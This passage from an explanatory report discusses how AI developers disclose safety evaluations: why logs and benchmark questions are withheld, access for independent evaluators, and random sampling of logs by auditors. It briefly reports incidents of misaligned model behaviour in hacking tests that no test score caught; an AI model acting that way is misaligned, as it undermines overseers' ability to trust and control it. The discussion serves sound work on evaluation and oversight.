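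Full logs are harder to publish because they can contain working jailbreaks and private data. OpenAI, for example, builds some of its safety tests from real users' conversations. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also withhold their methods for getting the best performance out of a model, because these methods are commercially valuable or could help attackers.

Publishing test questions can spoil the test if a later model trains on them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. Reed and colleagues accept this as a reason to withhold a whole benchmark, but not a single question with the dangerous details blacked out. Their example is a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in the report for Opus 4. Without one sample question, readers can't tell whether the test requires a model to recall facts or to plan.

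### Access for independent evaluators

When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Kaur adds that independent bodies should keep test sets that developers can't see and assess whether a test could support the developer's claim.

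Developers already give outsiders some access. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that findings from METR's external testing were consistent with one of its own assessments. That is useful, but readers learn more when the tester describes what it saw and what it could not check. In the same card, Anthropic raised its assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents in hacking tests. No test score had revealed those incidents, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine the records as well.

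Who selects the logs matters as much as who reads them. For example, OpenAI set the time period for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. If the shop's vendor picks 50 conversations to show an auditor, it can pick 50 good ones, perhaps unintentionally. The auditor should get a list of every attempt, including errors and skipped tests, draw a random sample from it, and compare the sample with the refund ledger. The public statement can then give the number of attempts listed, the number the auditor checked and the number of wrong verdicts, without printing any prompts.
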